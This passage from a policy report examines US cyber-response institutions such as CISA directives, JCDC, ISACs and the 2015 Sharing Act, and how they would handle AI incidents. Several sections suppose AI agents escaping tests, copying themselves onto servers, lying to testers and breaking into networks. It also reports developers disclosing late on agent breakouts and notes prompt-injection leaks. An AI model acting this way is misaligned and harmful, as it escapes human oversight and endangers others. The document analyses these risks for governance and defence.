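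The directive applies directly to contractors only if their contracts say so, but the government can also put pressure on cloud companies through certification. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal agencies, responded to the directive by bringing forward its own rules on fixing flaws from June 2027 to December 7, 2026. It plans to revoke the certification of any service that still isn't following them after March 7, 2027. A cloud company can refuse to comply, but it would lose federal customers. This pressure works much better over months than during an emergency, and it has little effect on a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

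### The November 2026 alert

On November 30, 2026, CISA warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use AI agents to carry out stages of a cyberattack. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five such tools, including ARTEX and Cairn. CISA had already responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. The tools let attackers hit more targets faster with the same basic techniques.

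The alert is advisory. It "urges" organizations to take systems off the internet where they can, install patches promptly, limit what each account can do, keep better logs and rehearse their response. For patching, it recommends Binding Operational Directive 26-04 as a guide. Federal agencies are legally required to meet the directive's deadline for fixing a flaw, but a water company can leave the same flaw unpatched for a year.

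CISA could have issued an emergency directive to agencies along with the alert, but there was probably nothing for them to disconnect. Agencies could disconnect Orion because it ran on their own networks, but attackers run these AI tools on their own machines. Agencies can only make themselves harder to attack, which the standing directive already requires.

Even compulsory deadlines are slow compared with these attacks. John Harmon of Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic sells security software, so the figure deserves some caution. But if it is roughly right, a three-day deadline can prevent a break-in only when the agency patches before the attacker arrives. Stopping a break-in already under way would depend on people and tools inside the agency with permission to act at once.

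### Court-authorized removal from private servers

CISA cannot give orders about private machines, but the government can sometimes use a search warrant to reach them, as the FBI did after the Microsoft Exchange break-ins of 2021. The hackers had installed web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. Microsoft disclosed the Exchange flaws on March 2, and CISA issued an emergency directive to civilian agencies the next day.

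On April 9, a federal court in Houston gave the FBI a warrant to remove the web shells that remained on private servers. The FBI connected to each web shell with the hackers' password, copied it as evidence, and sent a command that made the server delete it. The FBI also had to try to notify the servers' owners.

The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Judges can normally approve searches only in their own districts. A 2016 amendment lets one judge approve remote searches in many districts if the suspects have used technology to hide a computer's location, or in some hacking investigations where the damaged computers are in five or more districts. The Justice Department has since used warrants to remove malicious code in other cases, including an operation announced in January 2025 that covered more than 4,000 American computers.

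The warrant only allowed the FBI to remove particular web shells over two weeks. The FBI did not fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other malicious software, so hackers could have broken back in. Owners of private servers also waited more than five weeks after Microsoft's disclosure for the FBI's help, while federal agencies had their orders a day after it.

A warrant could help if a criminal used an AI tool to plant copies of a malicious program on thousands of servers, because the FBI could ask a court for permission to delete them. A warrant would be harder to get if an AI agent had copied itself onto those servers without instructions from anyone. A warrant requires probable cause to believe that evidence or tools of a crime are on the machines, and the hacking offenses behind the five-district rule require knowledge or intent. Prosecutors would have to argue that a person had committed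 a crime, perhaps by letting the agent continue after learning what it was doing. Even with a warrant, deleting the copies would leave the original model running lawfully on its developer's servers.

### Whether CISA could make agencies switch off an AI model

If CISA learned that a popular AI model was leaking files agencies gave it, it could very likely order civilian agencies to stop using the model. The statute allows any lawful action that protects agency systems from an information security threat, and Emergency Directive 21-01 listed the banned software by version number. In 2017, Homeland Security issued a binding operational directive requiring agencies to start removing products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, within 90 days. The department acted on the risk that the Russian government could exploit the software and did not wait for a break-in at an agency.

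CISA's power is weaker when the danger lies outside the government's computers, because emergency directives can only protect agency information and the systems that handle it. If an AI model gave someone instructions for making a biological weapon, CISA would have little basis for ordering the Treasury to stop using that model to draft letters. Congress could still require the Treasury to stop by statute. In December 2022, for example, it passed a law that named TikTok and ordered its removal from government devices.

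The case for an order would be less clear-cut if an AI agent broke out of a test at a private company. CISA could reasonably suspect that the same model might break through the limits on an agency's network, and reasonable suspicion is enough to justify an order. But CISA would also have to choose the least intrusive means, which might be taking away the agents' passwords and tools while letting staff keep using the model as a chatbot. CISA and its partners already recommend limiting agents' access in their guidance on adopting them, which is not binding.

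Agencies would also have to know where they use the model, which is harder than finding Orion. Orion ran on their own machines, so they could search for a particular file. Many AI models run on a developer's servers and reach an agency through another company's product, such as a search tool or a help desk. The product's maker may switch models without telling its customers.

Under an executive order of December 2020, agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. A list of uses, updated once a year, would be of limited help on the night of an emergency. The asset tags that Binding Operational Directive 26-04 requires would not fill the gap either. They record whether something is a server, an application or a network device, but have no field for the AI model inside it. A usable inventory would need, for every system:

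- the model, its version and its developer
- the company whose servers run it, and any product that contains it
- the accounts, data and tools its agents can use
- the person who can cut it off at any hour
- the work that would stop, and how staff would do that work without it

Whether agencies comply quickly could depend on the last item. An agency can stop using a drafting assistant in minutes, but it would hesitate to switch off a model that sorts benefit claims or protects its network, particularly if no remaining staff know how to do the job by hand.

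Even if every civilian agency complied, the model would still be running almost everywhere else. Agencies can block their connections to a developer's servers and cancel their accounts, but they can't shut the servers down. The developer could keep serving banks, hospitals, power companies and foreign customers. Military and intelligence users would need separate orders, and if the model's weights were publicly available, anyone who had downloaded them could keep running it.

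A public directive would still influence some of those users. CISA published its SolarWinds order partly so that companies would check their own networks, and Wales urged "all our partners" to do so that night (Edwards, 2020, *CISA Warns Agencies of SolarWinds Orion Compromise via Emergency Directive*). An order to drop a well-known AI model would frighten many companies into dropping it too, and might persuade its developer to withdraw it. But the order would be only a warning to those companies, and a developer that disagreed with CISA could keep the model running.

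## The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's voluntary partnership with companies for planning against cyberattacks and sharing information about them. It lets CISA work with the private firms that its directives cannot bind. CISA launched it on August 5, 2021, less than eight months after FireEye found the SolarWinds hackers, whom the government had not yet detected. By May 2024 it had 321 partner organizations from 12 sectors of critical infrastructure, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), a report by outside experts CISA had asked for advice.

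### The law behind it

Congress created an "office for joint cyber planning" inside CISA in a defense act that became law on January 1, 2021. CISA built JCDC on that authority, although the name does not appear in the statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint cyber planning office* provision, the office writes plans for defending against cyberattacks and recovering from them. It has a central planning staff and representatives from Homeland Security, the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It must regularly consult states, companies, owners of critical systems, and information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which the firms in a sector usually run for themselves.

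The statute requires the head of the office to coordinate, consult, run exercises and support others in carrying out plans. It does not let the office give orders to companies or other agencies, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores a plan. The office can instead draw on the "capabilities and authorities" that participating agencies already have. For example, the FBI could seek a warrant to carry out its share of a plan, and CISA could issue an emergency directive to civilian agencies.

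The office also helps agencies draw up agreements in advance, so that they can carry out a plan quickly once an attack begins. Similar agreements could be useful for AI. A developer might agree beforehand to suspend any account that attackers were using and to keep its logs for investigators. But the agreement would be voluntary, so the developer could back out once an attack began.

### How companies join

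A company asks to join by emailing CISA. JCDC welcomes operators of critical infrastructure and anyone else with useful expertise or a good view of what attackers are doing, according to CISA's 2024 *JCDC FAQs*. The people a company sends should work on security operations, such as analyzing threats or responding to incidents, because JCDC is not a forum for policy. Members include security firms, internet and cloud providers, and infrastructure operators. JCDC also exchanges warnings with more than 100 cyber defense organizations abroad.

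CISA expects members to contribute information as well as receive it, but describes participation as voluntary. Membership doesn't affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts, so CISA can't use contracts to reward members that share information or punish those that don't. It could presumably stop inviting a company that never contributed, but then the company would miss some early warnings and CISA would lose the chance to learn what the company knew.

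Most of the collaborative's projects involve no more than 20 organizations, and many involve far fewer, because companies are reluctant to discuss a live intrusion in front of hundreds of others. As a result, a member that isn't part of a project may hear about an incident only when CISA publishes its advice.

### From a company's report to published advice

Suppose a cloud provider notices attackers using a new method to steal passwords. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, described in more detail below, sets out how JCDC would handle the report:

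1. The provider tells CISA by email, through an encrypted web form, or in one of JCDC's channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It marks the information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels that runs from red (only for the people who receive it) through amber and green to clear (no limit).
2. CISA sorts the report by urgency and checks it against what it already knows. It may ask other members whether they have seen the same thing, or open a smaller channel for the companies best placed to help.
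3. CISA combines the findings, removes details that would identify the source, and decides what to do. It can notify victims, pass on ways to detect the attack, or work with companies to disrupt the attackers' servers.
4. CISA publishes advice if the labels allow it, and credits the provider only with the provider's approval.

Neither side has a deadline at any step. The process ends with advice, which the recipients may or may not follow.

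### The Log4j response

JCDC was four months old when it faced its first big test, a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of other products. In late 2021 a researcher found that an attacker could take over a machine by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

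The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the fullest account of the response. The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that President Biden set up to study major incidents. Its review and CISA's statements at the time give this sequence:

- On November 24, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j.
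- On December 9, details appeared on the Chinese messaging service WeChat before Apache had released its fix. Reports of attacks soon followed on Twitter.
- On December 10, Apache released the fix, and CISA urged everyone to install it.
- On December 11, a Saturday, CISA (2021) announced that JCDC had formed a senior leadership group, which included the FBI and the NSA, to coordinate action and pool information on the flaw and the attacks.
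- On December 13, CISA held a national call with operators of critical infrastructure. It also opened a web page of guidance and a public list of affected products, to which researchers and software makers contributed.
- On December 14, Apache fixed a second serious flaw, which meant that many companies had to update again. By then the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.
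- On December 17, CISA issued an emergency directive that gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaws.
- On December 22, CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from four allied countries published technical advice. This advisory, CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities* (2021), noted that JCDC's industry members had helped CISA write earlier guidance.

JCDC's clearest achievement was getting information to CISA sooner. Members gave CISA 17 threat analyses that it would otherwise have seen only days later, when the companies published them. Members also supplied some material they never published, which CISA used to improve its advice. CISA set up separate Slack channels for companies and for federal agencies, and one member told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the channels were especially helpful early on.

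How much this reduced the damage is less clear. By July 2022 the board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. But companies mostly didn't have to report attacks, and many weren't collecting the data. Many people also first heard of the flaw on Twitter, where unverified advice sometimes appeared before the official guidance. The board's praise for JCDC deserves a little caution too, since CISA's director commissioned the review and CISA supplied resources for it.

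After the advice went out, fixing the flaw depended on the owners of the affected machines. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that adding Log4j to the catalog of exploited flaws "compels" civilian agencies to fix it and "signals" to everyone else that they should, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Quick Action on Log4j Critical Vulnerability*. Seven months later, many organizations had still not fully patched their systems. Some lacked the staff, some were waiting for a supplier's update, and others did not know where they were using Log4j because it was hidden inside other products. Even a cabinet department that had been ordered to fix the flaw spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

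The strongest pressure on private companies came from a regulator outside JCDC. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from flaws like this one. The board recommended that more federal and state regulators use their powers this way to make companies follow CISA's guidance.

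An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers would be easier to fix than Log4j in one respect, because the developer could correct or withdraw it for every customer at once, while Log4j required separate work by thousands of organizations. JCDC could do a great deal if the developer cooperated but very little otherwise. A model whose weights anyone can download would be much more like Log4j.

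### What auditors and members have criticized

The most common complaint about JCDC is that its membership and purpose are unclear. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee heard praise for the near-real-time exchange of intelligence during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but it found that JCDC needed clearer rules on who could join, how, and what members had to do to stay. It asked for information-sharing criteria within 60 days. It also recommended a roster of members' skills, so that CISA would know whom to call in a crisis, and an exercise at least twice a year to test the arrangement. The roster seems late, since JCDC had been running for almost three years by then.

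In March 2024, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that "bureaucratic and institutional challenges" within the government could confuse JCDC's participants and hamper sharing (Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*). Technology experts at the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs called JCDC promising but still in an "infantile state", according to the security newsletter OODA Loop.

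Federal auditors have looked mainly at the larger threat-sharing system around JCDC. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked CISA to assess whether agencies had the right mix of central and sector-by-sector channels for sharing threats. GAO later made this a priority recommendation and asked CISA to consider whether to retire some channels, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Adds Improving CISA Info Sharing to Priority Recs List*. Without changes, a company with an urgent warning may have to choose among JCDC, its ISAC, its sector agency, the FBI and the NSA.

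The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General found similar weaknesses in two related programs. In January 2024 it criticized CISA's "inconsistent collaboration" with the Environmental Protection Agency and the water industry and blamed a lack of formal arrangements, according to Government Executive's *CISA needs better collaboration with the EPA and water sector, watchdog says* (2024). In a later review, it recommended that CISA decide whether to keep its automated system for sharing threat data after September 2025.

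CISA has accepted some of this criticism. Homeland Security agreed with GAO's recommendation but promised only that CISA would work with the White House's cyber director on whether a full assessment was feasible. CISA says publicly that it chooses participants for each project by their expertise, to balance broad membership against trust. That explains why the groups are small, but not what an excluded company would need to do to join.

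### After the staff cuts

CISA lost roughly 30 percent of its staff in 2025 through buyouts, layoffs and resignations, falling from about 3,400 employees when President Trump returned to office in January to about 2,400 by the end of the year. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed to make most of the reduction permanent by cutting the agency's funded positions from 3,732 to 2,649. JCDC also relied on contractors, and it lost many of them in mid-2025 when a support contract expired.

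The administration has described the smaller CISA as refocused on its core mission. The agency still publishes joint guidance, including the AI practices of October 2026 and the alert on AI attack tools that November. But guidance is written over several months, so publishing it doesn't show that CISA could still answer dozens of companies over a weekend, as it did for Log4j. Unlike a regulator, which keeps its legal powers when it loses staff, a voluntary partnership depends on members believing that someone competent will read their reports and send back something useful. The count of 321 partners dates from before the cuts, so it is weak evidence of how many companies are still active.

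Outside scrutiny has also weakened. In January 2025, Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board and the panel that had assessed JCDC. The board was then reviewing the Salt Typhoon break-ins.

### The two AI exercises of 2024

JCDC began preparing for AI incidents while CISA was still near its full size. In 2024 it ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through what they would do at each stage of an imaginary emergency. Together, the exercises involved about 150 AI specialists from federal agencies, companies and foreign partners. Microsoft hosted the first in Reston, Virginia, in June, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco in September.

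The first exercise covered how an attack on an AI system differs from an ordinary cyberattack, and what companies and agencies would need to tell each other. The second simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants in the second exercise tested a draft playbook for AI incidents. The participants included AI companies and critical infrastructure firms that were adding AI to their operations.

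The exercises brought together people who might have to work together in a real incident, and let CISA fix its draft before publishing it. But they covered "cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system", so they did not test how agencies would respond to a model that was dangerous without a security breach. Research institutes have since run exercises on wider AI emergencies.

### The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

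CISA published the playbook on January 14, 2025, with a fact sheet that contains the playbook's reporting checklist. CISA said in its announcement that the playbook's voluntary processes can protect organizations "if adopted". According to the fact sheet, CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the playbook imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law.

The checklist tells a company what to include when it reports an AI security incident or a weakness that someone could exploit:

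| Subject | Examples of what CISA asks for |
|---|---|
| The event | Whether it was an incident, an attempt or a weakness, and how confident the company is |
| Detection | How the attacker got in, the internet addresses involved, and the times |
| Known weaknesses | Flaws that attackers are using, or that worry the company |
| The AI system | The model's name, version, developer and training data, and any agents in use |
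| Victims | Who they are, how many, how badly they were harmed, and which outside systems the model could reach |
| Wider effects | Spread through the network, stolen data, and effects on suppliers or infrastructure |
| Fixes | What the company has done, such as going back to an earlier model |
| The attacker | Identity, methods, tools and the access gained |
| Technical evidence | The prompts that made the attack work, and the model's responses |

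Organizations outside JCDC can also use the checklist. Companies can send incomplete reports, and CISA asks for "early and often" sharing because the cause of an AI failure can be hard to find. But a company with a working demonstration of a flaw that is not yet public should send it through CISA's confidential vulnerability reporting page rather than the shared channels.

CISA can share a company's report with other companies, agencies, states and foreign partners only as far as the company's color label allows. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act) gives companies some legal protection, but only for sharing technical signs of a threat and measures to defend against it. That protection might not cover an email describing an AI model's strange behavior.

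Several of these questions would help in an emergency with an AI agent. CISA could use a list of the outside systems the agent could reach to decide whom to warn, and other users could check the model's version to see whether they had the same one. But the checklist has detailed questions about an attacker and none about what the operator had told the agent to do. It also omits what responders would need to know first: whether the agent is still running, whether it has copied itself elsewhere, and who can shut it down.

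### The safety incidents it leaves out

The playbook excludes AI safety, which it describes as including "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment". It tells companies to deal with such risks promptly under their own procedures. It also leaves out fairness and ethics.

This limit is sensible because CISA's expertise and most of its legal authority concern computer security. A playbook that covered every harm from AI would also have needed agreement from health regulators, product safety agencies and many others, and might never have been finished.

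The limit works well enough when an incident is clearly inside or outside the playbook's scope. The playbook covers the theft of a model's weights, or an email whose hidden instructions make an AI assistant leak customer records. It does not cover a chatbot that gives a user dangerous medical advice, or a model that explains how to make a biological weapon.

A runaway AI system can cross that line. An AI agent in a developer's test might start ignoring its limits and looking for a way onto the internet. The developer would see the problem first, but with no attacker or outside victim, its staff might reasonably conclude that they have a safety problem and nothing to report to JCDC. If the agent breaks into a cloud provider an hour later, the provider has a security incident and can use the checklist, but it may not know that the intruder is an AI agent or where it came from. If the agent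 then reaches the controls of a chemical plant, the playbook covers the break-in but not the danger to people living nearby.

The developer could have given the most useful warning in the first hour, when the agent would probably have been easiest to stop. Nothing in the playbook forbids a developer from calling CISA that early, and CISA says it welcomes any information. But the developer would have had to think of calling, and its lawyers would have had to accept that the legal protection might not apply. CISA's staff would then have had to respond without an agreed procedure.

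The October 2026 guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA partly fills this gap by asking developers to notify the government of control incidents, but it came 21 months after the playbook, and both are voluntary.

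## Sector information-sharing centers and the law that protects them

An ISAC, one of the sector centers that JCDC consults, collects warnings from its members, checks them, and passes them on to the others. CISA runs JCDC, but companies own or govern most ISACs, and a firm can use one without telling the government anything. ISACs sometimes help members coordinate but have no power to direct them.

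### From one proposed center to more than two dozen

Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) began with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton signed in May 1998. Banks, power companies and telephone networks had come to depend on computers that the government did not own or monitor. The directive told federal officials to encourage companies to set up a center to share information about threats, and left the design largely to the companies. It suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model because that agency's technical experts constantly exchanged information with people outside government. The new center would have no regulatory or law enforcement duties.

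PDD-63 proposed a single center for all industries. Companies instead built separate centers by industry, because a bank and a power plant use different equipment and answer to different regulators. The financial industry opened the first in 1999, and there are now more than two dozen.

A typical ISAC is a nonprofit with a board drawn from its members. Members pay an annual fee, usually higher for larger organizations, that funds a secure website, regular exercises, and analysts who work out which incoming reports matter. A small bank with two IT staff can therefore get analysis it could not afford alone. A persistent weakness of the arrangement is that the bank can also read other members' warnings for years without contributing any of its own.

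### How one warning travels

Suppose a bank's security software notices an employee's computer contacting an unfamiliar server at night. The bank's analysts find that the employee opened a fake invoice, which installed a program for stealing passwords. The warning might then travel like this:

1. The analysts write down what another bank would need to recognize the attack: the server's address, the program's digital fingerprint and the wording of the email. They take out customers' names.
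2. The bank sends the report to its ISAC, with or without its own name, and attaches a label that limits who else may see it.
3. The ISAC's analysts compare it with other reports. If two more banks have seen the same server, the warning becomes more urgent. The analysts can put questions to the first bank without telling other members who it is.
4. The ISAC sends members a version that doesn't identify the source. Some feed the server's address straight into their firewalls, and others search their records for past contact with it.
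5. A member that finds the same program reports back, and the ISAC updates the warning. If the label allows, it also tells the Treasury, CISA and the ISACs of other sectors.

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, the same system that JCDC uses. British officials devised it in the early 2000s, and an international association of incident response teams now maintains it. It has five settings:

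- **Red:** only the individual people who receive the information may have it.
- **Amber with "strict":** recipients may share it inside their own organization, with those who need it.
- **Amber:** recipients may also share it with clients who need it to protect themselves.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their wider community, but not publicly.
- **Clear:** anyone may have it.

The labels have no legal force of their own, but a member that ignores one may lose access or its colleagues' trust, and may breach a confidentiality agreement it signed on joining. Labels can also delay warnings that people outside the sector need. If a bank marked a report about a faulty AI agent amber, its ISAC would have to ask the bank before alerting hospitals that use the same agent.

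### Finance, electricity and local government

Three of the best-known centers differ mainly in who runs them and who pays.

| | FS-ISAC | E-ISAC | MS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Electricity companies | State, local, tribal and territorial governments |
| Run by | A nonprofit that its members own | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit |
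| Main funding | Members' fees | Charges that NERC collects from the industry | Federal money until 2025, members' fees since |
| Power to direct a member | None | None, although NERC has some | None |

FS-ISAC comes closest to the kind of center PDD-63 described. It has thousands of member firms in more than 70 countries, and it can warn them, run exercises with them and arrange calls between them. It cannot make members follow its recommendations, such as blocking a server. Pressure to take part comes from the federal banking regulators, which recommended in 2014 that banks of all sizes join. Unlike FS-ISAC, those regulators can order a bank to fix poor security.

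E-ISAC is part of NERC, which can fine the companies that E-ISAC serves. NERC writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid under a 2005 statute, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day, and in 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a utility for 127 violations of its security standards. A utility that had just found an intruder would hesitate to tell an organization that might fine it. NERC therefore keeps E-ISAC's staff apart from its enforcement staff and bars them from sharing what members report with enforcement.

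E-ISAC's own bulletins are advice. NERC separately issues formal alerts at three levels:

- A Level 1 alert, or advisory, gives information and needs no answer.
- A Level 2 alert recommends specific actions. Companies must acknowledge it and report by a deadline what they have done.
- A Level 3 alert lists actions that NERC considers essential. NERC's board must approve it first, and companies must again report what they have done. NERC did not issue one until May 2023, on preparing power plants for cold weather.

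Even a Level 3 alert does not create a new standard that NERC can enforce, although the company must answer it. A utility can reply that it has not taken a step and explain why. The answers are still useful. After the SolarWinds intrusion, NERC sent a Level 2 alert, and about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities that responded said they had installed the compromised software. A voluntary center could not have counted them as reliably. NERC could use a similar alert to ask every grid company whether it uses a particular AI model and what the model can control, without ordering anyone to switch it off.

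MS-ISAC shows what can happen when a center depends on government money. It began in 2003, and by 2025 it had more than 18,000 members, many of them towns and school districts that paid nothing for its warnings and round-the-clock monitoring staff. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million from its support for MS-ISAC and a sister center for election offices. The Center for Internet Security covered the gap from its own reserves for several months. CISA ended the funding agreement on September 30, and MS-ISAC began charging for membership the next day. Homeland Security also barred states from spending that year's federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC's services.

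CISA said it would help states directly through grants, free tools and its regional advisers. But a town that stops paying for membership also stops reporting, so the remaining members lose the information it would have shared. Small towns are probably the most likely to leave and the least able to manage alone.

Members value a center that can't punish them because early reports are often embarrassing and sometimes wrong. A security team can tell an ISAC that something looks odd without first asking its lawyers whether the report admits a violation. Being unable to punish members also limits what an ISAC can do about one that endangers others. It can warn everyone else or expel the member, but expulsion would cut off information from the company it most needs to hear from.

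### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

A company that passes on details of an attack takes some legal risks even if no regulator is listening. The 2015 Sharing Act reduces those risks for two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to identify or describe a threat, such as the address of an attacker's server. A defensive measure is a tool or technique for detecting or stopping one. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, and other accounts list these main protections:

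- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can sue a company for monitoring its own systems or sharing threat data in the way the Act allows. The broadcaster CNA notes that some monitoring might otherwise break rules on wiretapping.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors can exchange threat data without breaking competition law, though the Act gives no cover for fixing prices.
- **Disclosure.** Journalists and rivals can't obtain the information through freedom of information requests.
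- **Privilege and trade secrets.** A company doesn't give up its legal privilege or trade secrets by sharing.
- **Regulation.** Agencies can't use what a company shares against it in regulatory proceedings, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

The company must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. CNAS points out that the Act gives stronger protection, including the shield against lawsuits, to reports sent to the government through channels designated by Homeland Security. A developer that emailed an official at the Commerce Department about a dangerous AI agent might therefore have less protection than one that sent CISA the same facts.

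These protections cover only the sharing of information, not liability for the underlying incident. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's network, the hospital could still sue the agent's developer, even if the developer had promptly warned everyone. The Act also creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025, and has renewed it only for short periods since. The Act has lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites CISA's guidance. In September 2026, a stopgap funding bill moved the deadline to December 11, 2026. The Act was still in force at the start of December.

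Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but lawyers could argue about information shared during one. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiration, which would cover both gaps. A company deciding during a lapse whether to send a warning would not know whether Congress would make a renewal retroactive.

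Sharing seems to have continued anyway. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security firms that exchange threat data, has not seen much change without a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also judges that the 2025 lapse had little effect on sharing. But both gaps were short, and most companies probably expected Congress to act. Established members also had contracts and habits to rely on. A new center would have neither, and its founders would be asking companies to join under a law that might expire within weeks.

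The House has passed an annual defense bill whose Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate's version of the bill has been stuck since July, when a vote to begin debate failed. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, wants any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats are due to take over both chambers in January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defense bill's future as uncertain. Congress has already passed three short extensions and may well pass a fourth.

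The uncertainty also affects newer programs. Industry groups warned that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, depends on the Act's protections, in a letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

### An AI system that misbehaves without an attacker

The Act's definitions leave real doubt about whether it covers a report of an AI system that misbehaves with no attacker involved. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the inspectors general of seven agencies, paraphrases the central definition. A cybersecurity threat is generally an action on or through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm the system's security, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information it holds.

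Nothing there requires a human attacker. But the word "effort" suggests that somebody is trying to do something, and no court appears to have decided whether an AI agent can make one. The statute requires malice for some kinds of indicator, such as an attacker's reconnaissance, but not for a method of defeating a security control or for a security vulnerability. It is therefore broader than the summary in GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short review of the Act, which describes indicators as information on "malicious attempts to compromise a system". That description would seem to leave out an AI agent that nobody told to attack.

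The answer therefore depends on what the AI system did:

- **An agent breaks into another company.** The affected entity's report is almost certainly protected, since it describes an intrusion. The originating developer's account of how the agent got out and got in is probably protected as well.
- **A developer catches an agent trying to escape from a test.** If the agent found a flaw in the software that confines it, the flaw is a vulnerability and the developer can report it. If the agent only lied to its testers or made plans to copy itself, there may be no flaw to describe, and protection is doubtful.
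- **A model recommends the wrong drug doses or explains how to make a pathogen.** This is very unlikely to count. As under PPD-41, instructions for a pathogen put no computer system at risk, and wrong doses involve no unauthorized effort against one.

Even a report that qualifies may be only partly protected, because an indicator covers only the information necessary to describe or identify the threat. The flaw and the agent's route through the network would fit that definition. The operator's instructions to the agent, the record of the agent's reasoning and the details of its training might not, although responders would want all of them. A cautious lawyer could tell the developer to send CISA only the details of the flaw and the route.

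According to Bureaucracy Times, experts GAO consulted for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cited uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. They also said that threats specific to AI are hard to report because the Act predates generative AI. Section 1706 would add a definition of AI to the Act, but this would make such threats easier to report only if Congress also made clear that a threat can come from a system acting without instructions.

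Legal doubt is unlikely to be the only reason companies stay silent. According to CNA, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The Act can't protect a company from bad publicity or lost customers, which it may fear as much as a lawsuit. On November 12, 2026, the president's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

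### CIPAC and its replacement

ISACs handle warnings, but companies and agencies also need somewhere to agree on plans. For almost two decades they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which brought together councils of companies from each sector, matching councils of government officials, and a cross-sector council. Its main legal benefit was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups advising the government to hold open meetings and publish their records. The exemption mattered because power companies, for example, would not discuss the grid's weak points in public.

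The legal basis for CIPAC was the Homeland Security secretary's general power to set up advisory committees, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). A secretary could therefore end it without Congress's approval. Homeland Security canceled it in March 2025, less than four months after renewing its charter. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that infrastructure companies felt blindsided and that many lost access to federal threat intelligence and support they had relied on. Company-owned ISACs kept operating because the government could not close them.

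The replacement came almost 16 months later, on July 1, 2026, when Homeland Security published a notice setting up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its four kinds of council cover individual sectors, industries, regions, and threats that cross sectors, such as newly discovered software flaws. The councils advise the secretary through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice, *DHS* (2026). They cannot compel a company or an agency to do anything.

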